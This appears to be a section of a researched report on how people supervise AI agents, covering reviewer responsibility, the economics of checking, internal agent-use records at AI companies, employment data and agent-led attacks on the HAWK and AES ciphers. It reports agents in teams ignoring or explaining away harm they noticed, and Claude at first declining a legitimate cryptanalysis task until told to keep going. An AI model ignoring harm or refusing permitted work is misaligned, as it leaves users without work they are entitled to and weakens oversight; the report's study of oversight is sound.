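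Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system worked little better. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

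The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or passed it on. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing problems and trying to fix them statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. That estimate is correlational, but the researchers also intervened directly by naming a lead, which raised safety for most models. The explanation fits the news task less well. The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers deliberately set goals that could not be fully met.

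Psychologists have studied the same tendency in people since the 1960s, and a company that adds an AI reviewer to a human one may run into it too. An accountant, for example, may assume that the AI has looked for missing invoices when it has checked only the arithmetic. Based on the sepsis experiment, it may help to make either the accountant or the AI explicitly responsible for testing the finished work.

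### Catching rare and costly failures

As agents improve, checking remains worthwhile mainly where failures are rare but very costly, and there it has to be good. In the earlier example, a person could do the job for $400, a check cost $100 and each undetected failure cost $20,000. The share of failures that the check has to catch to pay for itself rises quickly with the agent's success rate:

| Agent's success rate | Share of failures the check must catch |
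|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 51% |
| 99.4% | 85% |
| 99.5% | Even a perfect check costs more than it saves |

If an AI gets 95 percent of jobs right, even a careless reviewer is worth paying. At 99 percent, a reviewer who checks ten jobs a day is given a failed one about once every two working weeks, and she has to catch more than half of these failures to be worth paying. People seem to check worst after long runs of success and when nothing looks wrong. The experiments above lasted hours and included many errors, so they probably overstate how alert a reviewer would be after months of good work from the AI.

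Rejecting work also becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good work. About 82 percent of her rejections are correct if the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, but only about 15 percent are correct if it succeeds 99 percent of the time. She and her colleagues may then learn to disregard her doubts.

One remedy Mitchell and her co-authors recommend is planting known errors in the agent's output. If the agent fails once in 100 jobs and the company plants errors in another four, the reviewer sees an error about every 20 jobs. The company can also estimate what share of errors she catches. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. She may do worse on the agent's own errors, because planted ones resemble mistakes that somebody has already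 thought of. Planted errors also make it easier for employers to monitor staff for other purposes, as the paper acknowledges.

A company could instead thoroughly check a random sample of jobs. Sampling misses most individual failures, but it shows when the agent has become less reliable. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 jobs, the company needs about 300 checks in a row without a failure. At $100 each, that costs $30,000, which is a lot for a small firm but little for one that runs the same job 100,000 times a year. Telling reviewers the results would also give them the feedback that most of the human-AI experiments lacked.

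Checks can also depend on the risk of the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major agent platforms are moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. Amazon's platform asks the user to confirm a straightforward action, and returns control to her when she needs to change details or add information. This saves attention for the decisions that need it, but someone first has to identify those decisions. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement about risk scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

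Agents that can identify their own doubtful work would make such sorting easier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's. Choosing the second system would therefore cut reviewing by about a quarter, an advantage the accuracy scores alone don't show.

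Some actions need a check before they happen. A careful review the next morning would come too late for the accountant's email to the supplier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found 60 in which the chance to intervene had passed before anyone could use it. In another 42, someone tried to stop the agent or take over but failed.

Finally, designers can try to make silent errors visible, since people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily caught visible ones. Programmers do this by writing tests that fail when the code doesn't work as intended. An accounts department could block any claim that a supplier owes money until someone has searched every inbox for a second invoice, which would have exposed the false $4,800 entry. Someone has to foresee a type of error before writing a rule for it, so this works best for tasks that a company has done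 and got wrong many times.

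## Records of agent use inside AI companies

The companies that build agents are among their heaviest users. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published some records of their own use, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Unlike benchmarks, these records cover work that somebody wanted done, including work with vague requests or faulty tools. But the companies sell agents, and they decided what to count and publish.

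### How OpenAI counts a success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to review its researchers' past sessions with coding agents and classify whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and kept only those whose outcome it could determine. It counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

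In November, OpenAI published newer figures with a revised method. These are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed some of the other tasks with human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that still held in October, agents completed at least 70 percent of such tasks when a person could step in, twice the unaided rate. This estimate is rough because the two reports differ in method and period. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging.

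Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
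| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, if researchers shifted from splitting their requests evenly between monitoring and inference code to making seven in ten requests for monitoring, agents' success rate would rise from 52 to 63 percent with no improvement in the agents.

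Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also declined. Agents seem to have taken over much of the help that colleagues used to give each other, which fits the agents' 72 percent success rate on technical questions.

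### Spending and agent-workdays

OpenAI values each researcher's agent use at the price an outside customer would pay. The median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, which is more than most employees cost. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its actual costs are presumably lower.

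An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including agents that run at the same time and subagents that other agents start. The figure doesn't measure results, since an hour of failed work adds as much to the total as an hour of successful work.

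By October, agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from about 0.5 in May. For someone working five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per day worked. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at peak times, and more than a tenth had at least 16. Nobody can follow 16 agents step by step, so these researchers must be giving most of their attention to instructions, results and agents that get stuck.

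People still supply most of the direction. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. A classifier might also miss some of those mistakes, as the AI judge of freelance projects did, and the true success rates would then be lower.

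### Google's code changes

Google's records suggest that agents can write most of the company's code while people still guide and review their work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 percent in October 2024 and that human developers review the AI-written code. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute.

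The 88 percent is a share of changes, not of working time. A change that took one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a programmer mostly wrote herself, so the figure doesn't show how much work is left for people. It also isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates, which classify whole tasks by length. It does mean that agents made at most about 12 percent of the changes without any steering.

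Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, concludes that some parts of AI research were being automated with people still involved, but that AI had not significantly sped up the research process as a whole.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how often agents finish tasks. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

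METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025, including models Anthropic had not released. Since then the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speedup of 1.4.

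The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

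METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, growth without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The share due to AI is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

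Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

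Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's access also allowed it to find that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

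METR gave little weight to staff's estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions. There is good reason for this caution, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

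### Are real-world horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI and Google records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do alone. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converts scores on the capabilities index into METR-style 80 percent horizons, he gets roughly six hours for the comparison with Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the companies' own figures. He also argues that the gap between benchmarks and actual use is growing.

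As a rough check, the table shows time horizons calculated from OpenAI's published success rates. Each month's horizon comes from drawing METR's type of curve through that month's two rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two time bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures extend it far below the shortest tasks used. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, because he had first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for bad requests and tool errors. Still, the calculation suggests that his conclusion about slow progress depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower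 than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's benchmark.

Naam's choice is reasonable for deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work, since even 80 percent is too low for most jobs where errors are costly. But the 80% horizon is also easier to distort. Suppose the classifier gets one task in ten wrong, whether the agent succeeded or failed. A measured rate of 46 percent then corresponds to a true rate of 45 percent, but a measured 80 percent corresponds to a true 87.5 percent. Impossible requests have a similar effect, because even a perfect agent would fail them. Here are October's horizons under several assumptions:

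| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates are exactly right | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| A tenth of requests were impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| A fifth of requests were impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| The classifier was wrong one time in ten | 2.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| A fifth were impossible and the classifier was wrong one time in ten | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes |

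Even in the last row, the gap between real work and Naam's nine-hour benchmark estimate is roughly tenfold. Correcting for impossible requests makes sense when measuring an agent's ability, but correcting for ambiguous ones makes less sense because an agent that works alone has to recognize when it doesn't know what someone wants. If it asks a good question and the researcher answers, the task may no longer count as unaided, even though asking was right.

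Differences in how quickly people work could explain the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's time bands are based on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those estimates describe an employee who knows the code, nine hours on METR's scale could be as little as 53 minutes on OpenAI's. If they describe a newcomer, this adjustment doesn't apply.

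Naam may also overrate agents. The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). If they hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, the agents' success rate across all the researchers' work would be lower.

Changes in what researchers delegate weaken his claim about the trend more than his claim about the level. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks. Tasks that would take a person three hours can vary greatly in difficulty, so if researchers delegate harder ones as models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem. OpenAI's researchers might also have learned to avoid requests that fail, which would make the success rate rise faster than ability, and the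 published rates can't separate the two effects.

Naam has therefore not shown that METR's benchmark is wrong by a factor of 33. But even under the table's most favorable assumptions, agents would fail one in five of OpenAI's 55-minute tasks.

### How supervised agents can still speed up work

A company can get a large speed-up from agents that usually need help. Suppose a researcher delegates tasks that would each take her four hours, and spends 15 minutes per task writing instructions and reviewing the result. The agent completes 35 percent of the tasks alone and another 35 percent after half an hour of her help, and she does the remaining 30 percent herself. She spends about 1.6 hours per task on average, so she works about two and a half times as fast, even though she steps in on 65 percent of the tasks. This assumes that she notices every failure and can do something useful while the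 agent runs.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a gain of this kind from a small pilot with a single task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People took part in every run. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helped compared with working without AI.

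When agents speed up some tasks, the company as a whole speeds up by less. If agents made half of Anthropic's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of about two could therefore both be roughly right, if staff were thinking mainly of the work that agents do well. Measuring output can also exaggerate the gain. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it and the engineer directing and reviewing. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

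OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. The researchers could then spend most of their day supervising agents and making decisions, even as agents do more of the work.

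## Surveys, usage data and employment figures from the wider economy

Most employers don't publish records like OpenAI's, so researchers use logs from companies that sell agents, surveys of people who build or use agents, and payroll data.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but she can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people did so in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks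 a question or the user interrupts.)

Anthropic thinks people are replacing one kind of supervision with another. Those who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rates of automatic approval and interruption are both averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the people who turn off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad results early on may have quit. The logs don't show whether the interruptions caught the errors that mattered, and users have no reason to interrupt over a defect they don't notice.

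The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and didn't jump with each new model. Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, though it acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Since the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, users who give it less autonomy may be making a sensible choice.

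Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by pausing for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context, which suggests that it didn't always pause when it should have.

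Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none, which inflates these figures, but it couldn't count any review that took place outside the record, which would lower them.

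Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if such actions were spread evenly, an agent that takes 50 actions per job would do something irreversible in about a third of its jobs.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list the decisions in each. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took about ten actions for each instruction. People in these sessions supervised mainly by giving directions and left most of the details to the agent.

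People who knew more about the subject got more out of the agent. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. About 15 percent of novices' sessions ended in a success that hard evidence, such as a passed test, could confirm, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with intermediate knowledge or better. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a professional programmer, which fits the view that agents complement expertise. But the model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and it counted the user correcting Claude, rather than Claude correcting the user, as a sign of expertise. A session that went well could therefore make the user seem more expert than they were.

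The study also leaves out sessions in which no one interacts with the agent, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. The 70 percent figure therefore covers only work that people were already directing and doesn't measure how much work agents do without human interaction.

### What counts as automated use

The best-known figures on automation and augmentation come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorts conversations into five types, two of which count as automation. In "directive" use, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user sends the result back for changes, such as a more casual tone in an email. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user develops a piece of work with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it.

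In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations in the Claude app were augmentation and 45 percent automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate more, and Anthropic classified 77 percent of their use as automation in its September 2025 report. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of this business use had dropped sharply by February 2026, while augmentation in the app had risen slightly.

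These categories don't separate supervised from unsupervised work, so the 45 percent is not an estimate of how much work people leave unchecked. The index would class the accountant's second version as automation although she reviewed the draft, and it would class a request for an explanation as augmentation even if the user accepts the answer without checking it.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate, on a five-point scale, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both ran on Sonnet models, which supports Feng and colleagues'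 argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. But some of this gap may exist because people choose Claude Code when they want to hand over a task.

Experienced users delegate more in some products and less in others. In the March edition, Anthropic found that people who had used the Claude app for at least six months were more likely to refine work together with Claude and much less likely to hand over a task outright. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users manually approve fewer steps. Perhaps people learn which method suits each product, or perhaps the two products attracted different kinds of early adopters.

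### Agents that companies have deployed

Companies that build agents for their own processes seem to keep their runs similarly short. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed agent builders for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the 60 agents in use or on trial for which they had an answer, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

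Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so their systems were closer to workflows than to agents in Anthropic's sense. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Other teams gave agents read-only access. One such agent writes reports on software faults, and engineers decide what to do about them.

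People also did most of the checking. In the survey, 74 percent of respondents relied on people to judge the output, and 52 percent used an AI judge, often together with people. Some teams had the AI judge send low-confidence cases to an expert, who also reviewed a random sample of its high-confidence cases.

Even in a random sample of 60 agents, the 68 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points. This sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found respondents through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams that named their models were using ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are far behind today's, so companies may well allow longer runs now.

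More recent surveys cover more firms but provide less information about supervision. Between February and April, the Banque de France questioned about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds used generative AI, and 31 percent of those had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. The two-thirds includes firms that were only experimenting and firms whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot for help, so it can't show how many firms run agents or how many run them without supervision.

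### Why a reliable agent may still have a supervisor

The people who build these agents worried most about reliability. When Pan and colleagues asked about their priorities, 38 percent put technical performance first, which includes reliability, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. The respondents were engineers, and a company's lawyers might rank the problems differently. In the interviews, teams whose agents deal with outsiders described tighter restrictions, including required human approval at critical steps, because a mistake could lose them trust or money.

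Liability is one reason to keep a human reviewer even if she rarely finds mistakes. If the accountant's agent wrongly accuses a supplier of owing $4,800, the supplier will blame the company, not the agent. A named reviewer gives customers someone to complain to, and may help the company show an insurer or a court that it took reasonable care.

The small cost model leaves out this benefit. In the example with a $20,000 loss, the $100 check saves only about $88 a job once the agent succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. But if having a reviewer is worth another $12 a job in cheaper insurance or retained customers, the company should keep her. A business whose clients pay for a professional's signature might keep a reviewer however often the agent succeeds.

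The law can also require human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that reconciles bank statements would probably fall outside the category. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

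Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that a person be able to intervene, not that they approve every action. Anthropic favors the same approach, arguing that requiring approval of each action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, because experienced users move away from approving each action anyway. But Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result. It also didn't measure whether experienced users prevent more harm than new ones.

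### What users expect and want

Workers may also have views about which tasks to give up. In the survey for its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described working with AI on something meaningful or having a career that still matters. Just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people evidently want both, so it is misleading to ask whether workers favor automation or augmentation in general. An accountant, for example, might gladly let AI handle the bank statement but insist on writing to suppliers herself.

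More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. Delegating may have benefited them, or optimists may delegate more. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and only 12 percent were women, so the survey is a poor guide to what workers in general want.

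### Fewer young people hired

Employers, too, mainly describe the change as junior jobs they no longer fill. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said AI had eliminated a role and someone had lost a job as a result, while about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support it. The economists chose the companies for variety from among Anthropic's customers, so the proportions don't apply to business in general.

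Payroll data show a similar pattern among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample grew. The difference came from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often.

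Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the automation and augmentation shares from the Economic Index to separate replacement from assistance. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly delegated tasks, but not where use was mostly collaborative. When they compared the measures together, a one-standard-deviation increase in automated use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers. More collaborative use was associated with slightly more growth for workers over 40.

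This is some of the most direct evidence for Brynjolfsson's older argument that technology harms workers when it substitutes for them but not when it complements them. But it relies on categories that count a carefully revised email as automation, and on data about how Claude users work rather than how the employers in the payroll data use AI. Occupations where people delegate a lot to AI may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

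Education is the most serious alternative explanation to AI. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts that gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which could be due to chance. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. But adjusting for degrees could also hide a real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some trends had diverged before ChatGPT and that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

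Research from France and Canada makes the evidence less consistent. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts in France. A Statistics Canada study from November used labor force surveys, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
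|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Change in permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2%, then 3.0% | 4.0%, then 3.3% |

The French figures show the same trend as the American ones, but the drop in hiring didn't mean that firms had fewer employees. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the number of young people's permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed jobs and 6 percent in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, a firm has fewer posts to fill. Nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms in the study used AI intensively, and the change in their total employment wasn't significantly different from the change at the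 other firms. The researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring appeared, so they can't tell whether AI caused it. French rules on ending permanent contracts may also lead firms to cut hiring before they cut staff.

In Canada, the hiring rate for young people fell by about 18 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI and by only about 6 percent in jobs where AI might replace people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. The hiring rate for jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that tariffs and swings in immigration make AI's effect hard to isolate. The study's age group includes teenagers, and it sorts jobs differently from the other two studies,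 so it doesn't refute them.

Even if AI did reduce hiring, these studies can't show whether agents worked alone. Payroll data look the same whether an employer needs nine accountants instead of ten because each has a good AI assistant or because an unsupervised agent does the tenth accountant's work. The timing suggests that autonomous agents didn't cause most of the American gap, which had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, several months before coding agents began to work dependably. Any effect AI had up to then probably came mostly from tools that people directed and checked.

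## Reported successes and failures of agents working alone

A detailed account of a single case sometimes shows how much an agent did on its own. The most useful accounts describe the task, how much people helped, what the work cost and how people verified that the result was good.

### Two attacks on encryption

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a US government competition for new standards. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic used agents running on Claude Mythos Preview to look for a weakness.

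Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several agents sharing an isolated environment with mathematical software and published papers. The one researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents examined the decisive idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

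HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, and the agents found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The effort took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the price outside customers pay.

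The attack is easy to check because it is a program that either recovers the secret key or doesn't, and someone who understands none of the mathematics could run it. According to The Hacker News (2026), it takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, which probably costs a few tens of dollars to rent. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, so the claim that they are weaker than believed rests on analysis, not a demonstration. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published, so they evidently found the analysis convincing.

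The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Claude at first treated progress as impossible and wouldn't work on the problem. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting. Once it was working on the seven-round version, it received only three substantive messages in three days, with instructions to keep to the target and look for something worth publishing. It found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, again for about $100,000.

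Nobody can run this attack, because it requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, spent nearly a month and several hundred hours gaining confidence in an idea that Claude had developed in a week. So the AES agents needed less direction than the HAWK agents but far more checking. Anthropic calls the AES discovery "fully autonomous" in one place and almost entirely autonomous in another. The second description is more accurate, since the agents would probably have given up without the first message. That message told them not to quit, which is supervision even though it required no expertise in cryptography.

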